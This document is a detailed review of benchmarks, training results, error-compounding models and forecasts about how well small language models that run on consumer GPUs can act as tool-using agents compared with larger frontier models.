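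In *EFFGEN*, Srivastaya, Hussain and colleagues (2026) built a harness for small models. It shortens the prompt, breaks up long sentences and turns instructions into bullet points. It also estimates how complex a request is before starting and splits complex requests into subtasks. On 13 benchmarks of tool use, reasoning and memory, the harness improved success rates by an average of 13.2% for a 1.5B model and 6.0% for a 32B model.

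Simpler prompts helped the 1.5B model much more than the 32B one (11.2% against 2.4%). Deciding when to split a task helped the 32B model more (7.9% against 3.6%). A good harness can therefore narrow the gap between sizes but not close it, because large models benefit too. These gains were reported by the harness's own developers, who compared it with other harnesses and with models running without one.

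### Tests that disagree about size

AgentFloor uses made-up data, which makes it easy to control but unlike most real work. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicMCPBench*, instead built 750 tasks from 121 real tool servers, including databases, web services and file stores. The servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. A model gets credit only if it produces the required effects in all three of its attempts. The researchers tested 24 models, including these:

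| Model | Size | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max (hosted) | not published | 51.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35B | 48.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31B | 42.5% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 4B | 27.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4B | 22.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8B | 22.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7B | 21.1% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 2B | 20.1% |
| xLAM-2 8B | 8B | 19.5% |
| ToolACE-2 8B | 8B | 17.5% |
| Hermes 3 8B | 8B | 13.2% |
| Hammer 2.1 7B | 7B | 9.7% |

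Kamiński and colleagues conclude that below about 30B, size predicts success only weakly, since a 4B model beats every 7B and 8B model. But they tested no local model between 8B and 31B, so the comparison covers only models of 8B and below. The 4B model is also newer than the models it beats. Within a family, larger models score higher. Gemma 4's score rises from 20.1% at 2B to 42.5% at 31B.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which fits on an RTX 5090 at 4 bits, came within three points of the best hosted model tested, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the hosted models did not include the largest ones from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also scored 21 points higher than Qwen3.5 4B, although it activates fewer parameters per token (3B). Some of that gap may be because it is slightly newer, but its larger total number of parameters probably helps too.

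Success fell from 39% on tasks that need one or two tool calls in sequence to 23% for three or four and 13% for five or more. If every call can fail, longer chains will fail more often at any model size. These figures are averages over all 24 models, so they don't show whether longer chains reduce success more for small models than for large ones.

The drop may also be somewhat smaller than it looks. To treat all models equally, the benchmark replays recorded answers from the servers, and a valid call that is missing from the recording returns an error. A longer chain gives a model more chances to make such a call. People who checked the strongest local model's results would have passed 230 of the 461 runs that the scorer failed.

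Agostino and D'Souza (2026), in *Herding CATs*, claim a minimum model size for agents. They tested 22 models from 0.6B to 35B on home hardware, with 115 practical tasks such as editing files, searching the web and writing scripts. Their harness gives each agent only the tools it needs, following the ALARA principle from radiation safety ("as low as reasonably achievable"). They conclude that models below 3B sometimes pick the right tool but can't reliably form its arguments or put several steps in order.

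The paper's own results are hard to reconcile with a floor at 3B. Qwen3.5 2B solved 63% of the tasks, slightly more than Gemma 3 27B at 57%. Its successes may have been mostly in the easier categories, since models passed about 80% of file tasks on average but only 30% of scripting tasks and 20% of tasks that require delegating work to another agent. Still, a score of 63% is well above any useful definition of a floor for the whole set.

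Agostino and D'Souza attribute the differences between families to training for tool use. Qwen3 4B scored 73%, well above Gemma 3 27B. OLMo 2 7B scored only 5%, while Qwen3.5 9B, which is not much larger, scored 78%. But each task had a six-minute limit, which puts large models at a disadvantage because they run more slowly on home hardware.

The paper also says that larger models always do better within a family, but its table shows three exceptions, including Qwen3 8B, which scored 65%, below the 4B model. Each model ran the tasks only once, so chance could explain all three. The trend is clear over larger steps in size, with Qwen3 rising from 4% at 0.6B to 81% at 30B, so size still helps when training is similar. The largest hosted models scored above 90%.

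### Training one model without changing its size

Model families differ in architecture and age as well as training, so a cleaner test of training's effect is to train one model further without changing its size. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this at Alibaba in *Agentic Qwen*, using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a high score.

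The training started with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, simulated the customers and the tools, and graded each attempt by how many subgoals it completed. It also made the tasks harder after every round of training. A flight-booking task might at first have only one path: search, book and confirm. In a later version, the flights are sold out and the agent has to look for a train. In another, a customer falsely claims to be entitled to cash compensation, and the agent has to check the claim.

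| Model | Average of seven tool-use tests | Telecom support | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23.8 | 7.9 | not given |
| The same after training | 47.4 | 53.5 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 36.2 | 31.6 | 37.3 |
| The same after training | 50.2 | 52.6 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 52.0 | 53.2 | 48.5 |

The telecom test is part of τ²-bench and counts towards the average, on which the 8B model closed 84% of the gap to a model 29 times its size. This is the strongest evidence here that poor agentic scores at 8B came from a lack of training rather than a lack of parameters.

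The training also resembled the test, since both involve a simulated customer, tools and a policy to follow. On GAIA, which asks questions that need web search and other tools, the 30B model closed only 39% of the gap. Lyu and colleagues say open-ended and long-context work remains hard for small models, and they attribute part of the gap to the models' context limit of 40,000 tokens.

The gains were shrinking after three rounds, as the scores approached those of the 235B model. That model wrote the tasks, kept only those it could solve and graded the answers, so its ability probably limited what the smaller models could learn. The method would produce the same pattern in a student model of any size, so the shrinking gains are not good evidence of a limit set by size.

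In *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling*, Jhandi, Kazi and colleagues (2025) show that a very small model can do well on a narrow task. They trained OPT-350M, a 350-million-parameter model that Meta released in 2022, on about 188,000 examples from ToolBench, a collection of requests that a model answers by calling web services. The trained model passed 77.6% of the benchmark's test requests, compared with 26.0% for ChatGPT and 30.2% for a 7B model trained to use tools.

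The 350M model had learned the benchmark's exact format, while the other models had to follow it from instructions, so its higher score does not make it a better agent than ChatGPT. Another version of ChatGPT graded the answers without running the calls, so a well-formatted sequence of calls could pass even if it would have failed in practice. Jhandi and colleagues acknowledge that training and test are closely linked and that the model may do worse with unfamiliar tools.

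On DynamicMCPBench, three models trained specifically to call tools (xLAM-2, ToolACE-2 and Hammer 2.1) scored below the general-purpose Qwen3 8B. Skill at writing correct calls apparently doesn't carry over well to unfamiliar servers and tasks with several steps.

Large models also do worse when tasks are more open-ended. In the main DynamicMCPBench test, each model sees the tools it needs plus eight others. When Kamiński and colleagues made four hosted models find their tools in a catalogue of 1,168, accuracy fell by 16 to 23 points, and the differences between the models nearly disappeared. Training can bring an 8B model close to a much larger one on well-defined service tasks, and 350M parameters may be enough for a fixed set of calls, but the results provide much less evidence about work where the agent has to decide what needs doing.

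### The case for small models in agents

In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA argue that most of an agent's work is narrow. They call a model small if it fits on a common consumer device and runs fast enough for one user. By that definition, they counted most models below 10B parameters as small in 2025, but the size limit rises as hardware improves, and a 27B model on an RTX 5090 might qualify.

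One argument for using small models in agents is that an agent uses only a few of a language model's skills. The harness restricts a general model to those skills with long instructions, and often requires its output in one exact format. A small model trained for those skills and that format should do the job as well, and may make fewer formatting mistakes. An agent can also use several models, so a small one can handle routine calls while a large one handles the rest.

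Agents also produce the data needed to switch to small models. Belcak and colleagues suggest that a company record its agent's calls, remove private information, group similar calls and train a small model for each group. They estimate that 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough. By their figures, a 7B model costs 10 to 30 times less to run than a 70B to 175B model. AgentFloor provides some support for the cost advantage, since Gemma 4 26B on a Mac cost $0.0022 per passed task and GPT-5 cost $0.0327.

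The main objection is that a larger model of the same generation will always understand language better, even on a narrow task. Belcak and colleagues reply that developers can train a small model for the task and let it reason for longer at little cost. They add that agents break complex problems into subtasks so simple that broad understanding hardly matters. Another objection is that a central provider can keep its hardware busy all day, which may make a large model cheaper per token than a small one that often sits idle. Belcak and colleagues accept that this question is open, and that the industry may stay with large models because it has already invested in them.

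The reply about subtasks is incomplete because some model has to divide up the problem. Arize's *NVIDIA’s Peter Belcak Distills Why Small Language Models are the Future* summarises a talk that recommends keeping a strong general model for planning and deciding. The EFFGEN results are consistent with this advice, since splitting tasks helped the 32B model more than the 1.5B one. A home user with one graphics card would have to run the planner on that card too, or pay for a hosted model.

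Dubach reports in *NVIDIA Likes Small Language Models* that Belcak and colleagues estimate small models could handle 40 to 70% of the calls in three open-source agents. Using small models for those calls could save a company a lot of money, but a home model that can handle only the easy calls will still fail most tasks if the other 30 to 60% include the decisions that determine whether the task succeeds.

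The position paper also relies on existing benchmarks, some of them narrow. One of its examples is xLAM-2 8B, which beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 on a tool-calling test. On DynamicMCPBench, the same model solved 19.5% of tasks, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a newer small model from Anthropic, solved 41.1%.

### Newer models on the same tests

A single round of tests can't show whether small models are still improving. That takes models of the same size from different dates on the same benchmark. The closest available comparison is between Alibaba's Qwen3 models from spring 2025 and its Qwen3.5 models from about ten months later. Agostino and D'Souza tested five pairs of similar size:

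| Qwen3 | Score | Qwen3.5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4% | 0.8B | 10% |
| 1.7B | 28% | 2B | 63% |
| 4B | 73% | 4B | 58% |
| 8B | 65% | 9B | 78% |
| 30B | 81% | 35B | 88% |

The average rose from 50% to 59%, partly because the newer models are slightly larger. The 4B model got worse. Newer models may take longer on each task and reach the time limit. On AgentFloor, Qwen3.5 2B took 11 seconds per run, compared with 4.5 seconds for Qwen3 1.7B.

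AgentFloor includes only one such pair. Between Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3.5 2B, the score rose from 40% to 80% on tier B and from 9% to 40% on tier C. It fell from 76% to 44% on tier A0, which involves no tools, and stayed at zero on tier E. Overall, the 2B model scored between Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B, which are four and seven times its size and were released ten months earlier. This means that the required size halved every 3.6 to 5 months.

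This is close to the densing law's 3.5 months, but one model tested on 30 tasks is weak evidence. The results for the 4B models point in the opposite direction, and a different pair would give a very different rate.

DynamicMCPBench covers three generations of Qwen models. Qwen2.5 7B, from September 2024, solved 21.1% of tasks, and Qwen3 8B solved about the same share, 22.1%. Qwen3.5 4B solved 27.3% at half the size of Qwen3 8B. Progress was faster from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5 than from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, but the models differ in size and three points are too few for a trend.

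Larger home models also improved quickly in 2026. In Alibaba's own tests, its 27B models made large gains on Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE within months. None of these comparisons suggests that agentic progress at a fixed size has stalled, but most cover only two dates, so they can't rule out a slowdown.

### Fixed, falling and rising floors

The tests do not establish a minimum parameter count below which no future training could produce a working agent. Agostino and D'Souza put the minimum near 3B, but a smaller model in the same study, Qwen3.5 2B, had already beaten that limit. General-purpose models below 1B still do badly, scoring 4% and 10% in that study, so a fixed minimum could lie in that size range. It could also be much lower, since developers have put less effort into making such small models work as agents.

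The minimum model size for a task could instead fall as training improves, which fits the data much better. The Qwen3 family needed 14B parameters to pass 80% of runs on AgentFloor's two-tool tasks, while Qwen3.5 needed only 2B. Lyu and colleagues produced a similar shift through training alone, when their 8B model overtook 30B and 32B models that had not received that training.

The minimum model size may also rise with task difficulty. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that the smallest model to reliably pass 60% of runs on a tier had 0.6B parameters for following instructions, 1.7B for a single tool call and 2B for two calls in a row. The increase is small and based on 15 tasks.

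The harder tiers can't show whether the rise continues. No model reaches 60% on them, including GPT-5, and the best open model on tier D has only 4B parameters. A test can show that a task needs a large model only if some large models succeed at it. Agostino and D'Souza's test partly meets this condition, since the largest hosted models pass over 90% of its tasks. But Qwen3.5 35B reaches 88%, so the test has few tasks that a home model can't do.

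The results best fit a minimum model size that rises with task difficulty and falls over time for any given task. Home models would then keep gaining the ability to do tasks that only frontier models could do before, while frontier models moved on to harder ones. A constant lag predicts the same pattern. Models of 27B to 35B are well above every threshold found in these tests. However, AgentFloor allows at most ten steps, and models on DynamicMCPBench averaged no more than five calls per attempt, whereas a DeepSWE task takes about 150.

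## Errors over long tasks and their relation to model size

Two models can score almost the same on ten-step tasks and very differently on 150-step ones, because a longer task gives each of them more chances to make a mistake. Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability s (its per-step reliability), that the steps are independent, and that one mistake ruins the task. Then for a task of n steps

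probability of success = s^n

If a model completes each step with probability s, the longest task it completes with probability p has ln(p) / ln(s) steps. For p = 50% and a small error rate, this is about 0.69 / (1 − s), so halving the error rate doubles the length.

| Per-step reliability | 10 steps | 100 steps | 150 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 0.05% | 14 steps |
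| 99% | 90% | 37% | 22% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 95% | 61% | 47% | 138 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 86% | 693 steps |

Models with 99% and 99.5% accuracy per step differ by half a point, which a 500-question test could not reliably detect. Their chances of completing 100 steps without an error differ by 24 points.

### Measurements across model sizes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that needs almost no knowledge or planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of many common words. At every turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of 4B to 32B and Gemma 3 models of 4B to 27B, without letting them reason first.

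Every model except the two 4B models was nearly perfect on the first step, but larger models kept the total correct for many more turns. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns, so its reliability over those turns averaged at most about 95.5% per turn. The benefit of size did not seem to shrink as the models grew, although four sizes per family are too few to fit a scaling law.

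Siraj and Barbati (2026), in *When Is Smaller Greener?*, measured per-step reliability on a consumer card, a 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti. They gave 15 open-weight models two kinds of conversation, each up to 150 steps long. In the order task, the model keeps the running total of a customer's order. In the tools task, it turns requests such as "add two mugs to that same order" into exact tool calls and has to remember what each order contains. Six of the models show the pattern, with lengths calculated from the formula:

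| Model | Order task: reliability | Half-success length | Tools task: reliability | Half-success length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 98.00% | 34 steps | 91.53% | 8 steps |
| Ministral 3 3B | 98.80% | 57 steps | 95.13% | 14 steps |
| Qwen3 8B | 99.80% | 346 steps | 94.76% | 13 steps |
| Ministral 3 8B | 99.69% | 223 steps | 97.04% | 23 steps |
| Ministral 3 14B | 99.85% | 462 steps | 97.79% | 31 steps |
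| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.95% | 1,386 steps | 98.78% | 56 steps |

Lengths above 150 steps are extrapolations, and each reliability figure is based on only 15 runs. Reliability rises with size but also depends on the model and the task. For example, Qwen3 8B does better than Ministral 3 8B on the order task but worse than the 3B Ministral on the tools task.

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested six open models, ranging from 1.2B to 671B parameters, and three hosted models on four artificial tasks. A curve based on constant per-step reliability fitted better than the two alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Among the open models, reliability rose with the logarithm of size, but the correlation was only 0.36, so size explains about 13% of the variation.

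One of Mittal's tasks is agentic. The model follows a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link to find the next one.

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 73% | 7% | 13% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

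All five models score 100% on two-step tasks, and on eight-step tasks the three large ones score far higher than the other two. On 16-step tasks the large models do badly too. If reliability per step were constant, Qwen2.5-72B's 87% on eight-step tasks would imply 98.3% per step and about 75% on 16-step tasks, but it scored 13%. Every score is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 attempts by each model at each length, but chance alone can't explain a gap that large. Output that the harness could not parse may be part of the cause, since it affected 21% of runs and was more common on longer tasks.

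Mittal's projections to real benchmarks are not usable. They give 42% success over eight steps at an average reliability of 61%, but 0.61^8 is about 2%.

More realistic tasks show the same widening gap. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, gave ten open models 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours. The next table gives the share of tasks that some of the models completed:

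| Model | Size | Up to 5 minutes | 30 to 120 minutes | Over 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo | 12B | 54% | 12% | 8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 24B | 74% | 63% | 56% |
| Qwen3 30B (mixture-of-experts) | 30B | 76% | 22% | 34% |
| Qwen3 32B | 32B | 81% | 44% | 52% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70B | 75% | 37% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671B | 93% | 85% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000B | 94% | 79% | 80% |

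Qwen3 32B trails DeepSeek V3 by 12 points on the shortest tasks and by 28 on the longest. But Mistral Small's performance drops less on longer tasks than that of Llama 3.3 70B, which is almost three times its size. Khanal and colleagues also put the Qwen3 models at a disadvantage by turning off the models' reasoning.

Scores seem to depend more on the number of steps in a task than on how long it takes a human. In document processing, a 45-minute job may need only four to eight tool calls, and the average partial-credit score fell only from 0.74 to 0.71 between the shortest and longest tasks. In software, a job of the same length needs 15 to 25 calls, and the score fell from 0.90 to 0.44.

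### Errors that lead to more errors

The formula assumes that a mistake at one step has no effect on the next. Sinha and colleagues tested this by rewriting the record of a model's earlier answers. The more wrong answers they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. They call this self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue a text full of errors with more errors.

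When the record of earlier turns contained no errors, larger models were more accurate at turn 100, and models above 200B parameters were nearly perfect. These models still became less accurate when the record contained errors. Greater size therefore helps a model handle a long context but does not prevent its earlier mistakes from reducing its later accuracy.

Errors also cluster in other experiments. In Mittal's longer runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. For several mid-sized models in Siraj and Barbati's order task, errors came later than they would at a constant error rate. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) describes two runs of one task with identical choices for the first five steps. One run finished at step six. The other switched to a different tool at that step, made 32 more calls off the usual path and ended without writing the required file.

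Long contexts also cause errors. In *Staying on Task* (2026), the accuracy of the best model, from DeepSeek, fell from 91% with about 4,000 tokens of context to 55% with 128,000. The models often applied the right procedure to the wrong items because they had misread the context.

A home user can save GPU memory by deleting old parts of the conversation, but whether this also helps with the problem above depends on the task. It helped in Sinha and colleagues' task, where the model needs only the latest total. In Mittal's tasks, shortening the history made success fall faster as tasks got longer, because it removed earlier work that the model still needed. Khanal and colleagues gave ten models a separate notepad, and none did better with it on long tasks.

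Agents can also recover from errors, which the formula does not account for. Siraj and Barbati, like Sinha and colleagues, count a task as failed after one wrong total, even if a later answer is correct. A coding agent that calls a function wrongly usually gets an error message and can try again. In the customer-service tests by Jang and colleagues, Gemma-4-31B usually recovered from calls to tools that did not exist.

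Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than the formula predicts, citing two of the weaker models as examples. They treat the 30-to-120-minute tasks as four times as long as the shortest ones, so they predict the score on those tasks by raising the short-task score to the fourth power. This gives 33% for Qwen3 30B, which scored 22%. But eight of the ten models scored higher than the same calculation predicts, including Mistral Small, which scored 63% against a prediction of 30%. The factor of four is a rough assumption, but these data don't show that errors generally compound faster than independent errors would.

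### The half-life of an agent

The best-known use of the formula measures task length in human working time instead of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. The 50% time horizon that METR reports would then work like a radioactive half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks.

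Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate change:

probability of success = e^(−(λt)^k)

Here t is the length of the task, λ sets the overall failure rate and k sets how that rate changes during the task. The hazard rate is constant if k = 1 and falls during a task if k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Stronger models had a lower λ but no consistent difference in k. In February 2026 Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and dropped the assumption of a constant rate.

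METR itself fits a third curve, a logistic one, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives its typical slope as about 0.6. At that slope, the odds of failure rise 1.8-fold each time the task doubles in length. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, the three curves give:

| Curve | Success on four-hour tasks | Longest task at 80% success | Longest task at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
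| Constant hazard | 6% | 19 minutes | 52 seconds |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 20% | 9 minutes | 3 seconds |
| Logistic, slope 0.6 | 23% | 12 minutes | 18 seconds |

Hamilton found that the Weibull and logistic curves fit about equally well, with each fitting seven models better than the other, so the data aren't enough to determine the length of task an agent completes 99% of the time. Estimates of the horizons have also become less certain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

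A falling hazard rate can be consistent with the experiments in which accuracy drops during a run, because METR's data compare different tasks and do not follow an agent through one task. Suppose an agent is 99.9% reliable per step on half of all tasks and 95% reliable per step on the other half. It would complete 79% of ten-step tasks, and a constant hazard rate would then predict that it completes 10% of 100-step tasks. It would actually complete 46%, because nearly all the successes at 100 steps come from the easier half. Mixing tasks of different difficulty therefore makes the hazard rate appear to fall even if no agent gets more reliable as it works. Hamilton also warns that task length and difficulty can't be separated in these data.

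### What reasoning costs and gains

Reasoning before each answer brought the largest improvement in Sinha and colleagues' experiments. Qwen3 models that reasoned were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. In a separate test of how many numbers models could add in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 could not manage four without reasoning, while R1, its reasoning version, could add over 100. Greater size did not make up for a lack of reasoning, since Kimi K2, with over a trillion parameters, failed above six.

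Sinha and colleagues found that larger models could still carry out longer tasks when all the models reasoned. A small model that reasons can outperform a large one that doesn't, but frontier models reason too. Training also matters a great deal among reasoning models. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in one turn, while Gemini 2.5 Pro could add only 120.

On one card, reasoning mainly adds time. At the RTX 5090's limit of about 120 tokens per second for a 27B model, a 150-step task with 50 tokens per step takes about a minute to generate. With 500 tokens of reasoning per step it takes about ten minutes, and with 2,000 about 42. If the harness keeps all the reasoning in context, the 75,000 tokens in the 500-token case also take up 4.6 GiB of cache in a design like Qwen3.6-27B. Some harnesses avoid this memory use by deleting the reasoning after each turn.

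Other ways of using more tokens worked less well. Sinha and colleagues let Gemma 3 12B answer several times per turn and took the most common answer, using as many tokens as step-by-step reasoning would. This helped slightly, but less than using a larger model. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals helped Gemma 3 at first, but the checks filled the context sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing from rechecking, because they made mistakes in the checks too.

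### Retries and tests

A user can also run the whole task again after a failure. If attempts are independent, five attempts raise a 37% chance of success to 90%. Siraj and Barbati show that the average time per completed task is then

time per step × n ÷ s^n

Applying this to their measurements on the RTX 5060 Ti gives the following times for the tools task:

| Model | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
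|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 21 seconds | 13 minutes | 35 hours |
| Ministral 3 3B | 24 seconds | 5 minutes | 1.8 hours |
| Ministral 3 8B | 22 seconds | 2 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 38 seconds | 2 minutes | 8 minutes |

The smaller models are faster on short tasks but much slower on long ones. Their times for 100 steps are only illustrative, since no run by Qwen3 1.7B got past 24 steps without an error. Energy use follows the same pattern. At 20 steps of the easier order task, a 3B model used a tenth as much energy per completed task as the 27B model. At 100 steps, Qwen3 8B needed little more than a quarter as much energy as Qwen3 1.7B.

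Running the attempts in parallel saves time, but each one needs its own cache. Five parallel attempts by a 27B agent, each with a context of 92,000 tokens, would only just fit on an RTX 5090 with 4-bit weights and an 8-bit cache. More attempts also don't help if the model fails the same way every time. *Capable but Unreliable* ran 22 models three times on each task, and it treats the tasks a model solved in only some runs as the upper limit on what better reliability could recover.

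Checking work along the way is far more efficient than starting over. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) calls a task stepwise decomposable if it splits into steps whose results a check can accept or reject. Suppose an agent divides a 100-step task into ten parts, tests each part after completing it and redoes any that fail. Suppose also that the tests catch 90% of faulty parts and never reject a correct one.

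| Per-step reliability | Success without tests | Success with tests | Average steps with tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 52% | 157 |
| 99% | 37% | 90% | 109 |
| 99.5% | 61% | 95% | 105 |

The best of these models succeeds about 100 times as often as the weakest without tests, but less than twice as often with them. The errors that still compound are mostly those the tests miss, so a home user may gain more from better tests than from a larger model. Testing works well for code, where tests take little effort and the agent can undo its changes, but badly for a research report with no automatic check or a payment that the agent can't reverse.

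Even the larger home models are too unreliable for actions that an agent can't undo. If a single attempt has to succeed with 90% probability, Siraj and Barbati's figures limit order tasks to about 9 steps for Llama 3.2 3B, 52 for Qwen3 8B and 230 for Qwen3.8 27B. On the tools task, no model they tested could go beyond about 9 steps.

### A steeper penalty but no fixed floor

Compounding errors do not set a minimum model size. At any reliability below 100%, the chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer but never reaches zero, and training can raise reliability without adding parameters. Compounding does set a practical limit, which depends on the model, the task and how long the user will wait. A 1.7B model that needs 35 hours for a job that a 27B model finishes in eight minutes is too small for that job, but a better 1.7B model or a good set of tests could change this.

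The compounding of errors over long tasks doesn't by itself lengthen the lag between home and frontier models. Once a home model matches an older frontier model's reliability at every kind of step, including recovery from errors, it matches that model on long tasks too. But a test made of short questions can suggest a match too early. A home model with 99% reliability and a frontier model with 99.5% look equal on such a test, even though the home model still has to halve its error rate to catch up.

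The Ministral models give a rough idea of how long that could take. From 3B to 14B, which is 2.2 doublings in size, the error rate per step fell by a factor of 2.2 on the tools task and by a factor of 8 on the order task. If doubling density has the same effect as doubling size, and density doubles every 3.5 months, halving the error rate takes about seven months on the tools task and two and a half months on the order task. A projection based on short questions could therefore miss a lag of that length. These estimates are weakly supported because they come from only three models in one family, and the 14B model's error rate of 0.15% on the order task is especially uncertain.

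Scores on long tasks can mislead in the other direction. Qwen's 27B models went from 13.3% to 42.2% on DeepSWE in about four months. If each task takes 150 steps and any error causes failure, the error rate per step fell from 1.3% to 0.6%. The score tripled while the error rate slightly more than halved. A small model can therefore score near zero on long tasks for years, as if it were too small to do them, and then improve very quickly.

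## Published forecasts and a projection from the measured rates

Scores on long tasks can stay near zero and then jump, which makes it hard to predict when a home model will match a particular larger one. Several people have still published dates. Most extrapolate from benchmark scores or from the densing law, and few say which test would show whether the home model has matched the larger one.

### Forecasts with a date

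In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) predicts that one 32 GB RTX 5090 will run a newer, much smaller model as capable as GLM-5.2 within about 18 months, which he places in late 2027. GLM-5.2 is a 744B open-weight model released in June 2026. Osman, who founded Osmantic, calls the estimate conservative. He expects the gap to the frontier to shrink but never to close.

In *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029* (June 2026), Pateder predicted that a model at the level of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released that month, would run on a 16 GB device such as an ordinary MacBook Air by early 2029. That date is for matching Fable 5's benchmark scores, and he expects matching its performance in real use to take another 6 to 12 months. He assumes that laptops will not improve, which makes the date conservative.

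Anthropic has not published Fable 5's size, but Pateder's date implies a size for any given halving time T. Suppose a 16 GB device has room for a 14B model at 4 bits. The 31 months to early 2029 contain 8.9 halvings if T is 3.5 months, so the forecast fits the densing law if Fable 5 has about 6,500B parameters. If T is 7 months, the forecast fits if Fable 5 has about 300B.

The blogger solresol adds up separate delays instead. The blogger expects other frontier companies to match Claude Mythos, Anthropic's strongest class of model, by the end of 2026. Open-weight developers would follow 4 to 8 months later, and a consumer GPU could run an equivalent model 10 to 20 months after that. This gives a date between early 2028 and spring 2029. The last delay is the longest and is not based on any measurement. Even its low estimate of 10 months is close to the entire lag between frontier models and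 consumer GPUs that Epoch AI found in 2025.

Yuchen Jin predicts faster progress in a post that Hesam (2026) shared in August. Jin expects a gaming PC to run a model of Fable 5's class at a decent speed by the end of 2027. He notes that in 2024 a PC with an RTX 4090 ran a 70B model at about 2 tokens per second, and that a PC with an RTX 5090 now runs the 284B DeepSeek-V4-Flash at about 24. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash takes about 150 GB at its original precision, so most of it sits in system memory. Jin's forecast is therefore for a whole computer, which makes it easier to meet than a forecast for the graphics card alone.

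The sceptics mostly write about the present or about smaller devices. vonng doubts that models of about 8B parameters, the size that phones and laptops can run, will make a qualitative leap by 2027. msukhareva wrote in mid-2026 that nothing remotely comparable to Anthropic's Sonnet or Opus models would run at home, even on €8,000 of hardware. Whether that was true depends on which Sonnet or Opus model is used for comparison. MiniMax-M2.5, which msukhareva says has run on a single DGX Spark, scores 146.8 on Epoch AI's ECI, almost the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025, which scores 146.9. The Sonnet and Opus models of spring 2026 score between 152 and 158.

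### How earlier forecasts turned out

Osman has one earlier forecast that has come due. In December 2025 he predicted that a single RTX Pro 6000, a professional card with 96 GB of memory, would run a model as good as Claude Opus 4.5. He says this happened by March 2026, but he judged the result himself and named no benchmark.

The ECI does not support Osman's verdict. Opus 4.5 scores 150.0, and the best open-weight model of any size that Epoch AI lists through March is Kimi K2.5, at 148.2. Kimi has about a trillion parameters, far too many for 96 GB. Their error ranges overlap, so Kimi may have been as good as Opus 4.5, but a model that fits on the card probably was not. His claim looks better on coding alone, because Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B tied with Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench in April.

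His forecast for GLM-5.2 may also have nearly come true after only two months. On 17 August, Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that the new 27B model was one point behind GLM-5.2. The index combines nine tests, including Terminal-Bench and a banking-support test as well as science questions.

The model scores 52 only when it reasons at great length. According to the vendor Qubrid, it scores 44 with medium reasoning and 35 without any. Artificial Analysis tests models at full precision, and the Hugging Face article *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) estimates that a 4-bit copy of a dense model usually loses one to three points. A home user running a 4-bit copy would therefore be two to four points behind GLM-5.2, and would wait a long time for each answer because of the lengthy reasoning. These scores also come from only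 one index, and Epoch AI's table, which runs to mid-August, has no score for the 27B model.

The best open models improved in the meantime. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports a score of 60 for GLM-5.3, which came out on 14 August. A home user can run a model roughly as good as last June's best open model, but it is still eight points behind this August's best.

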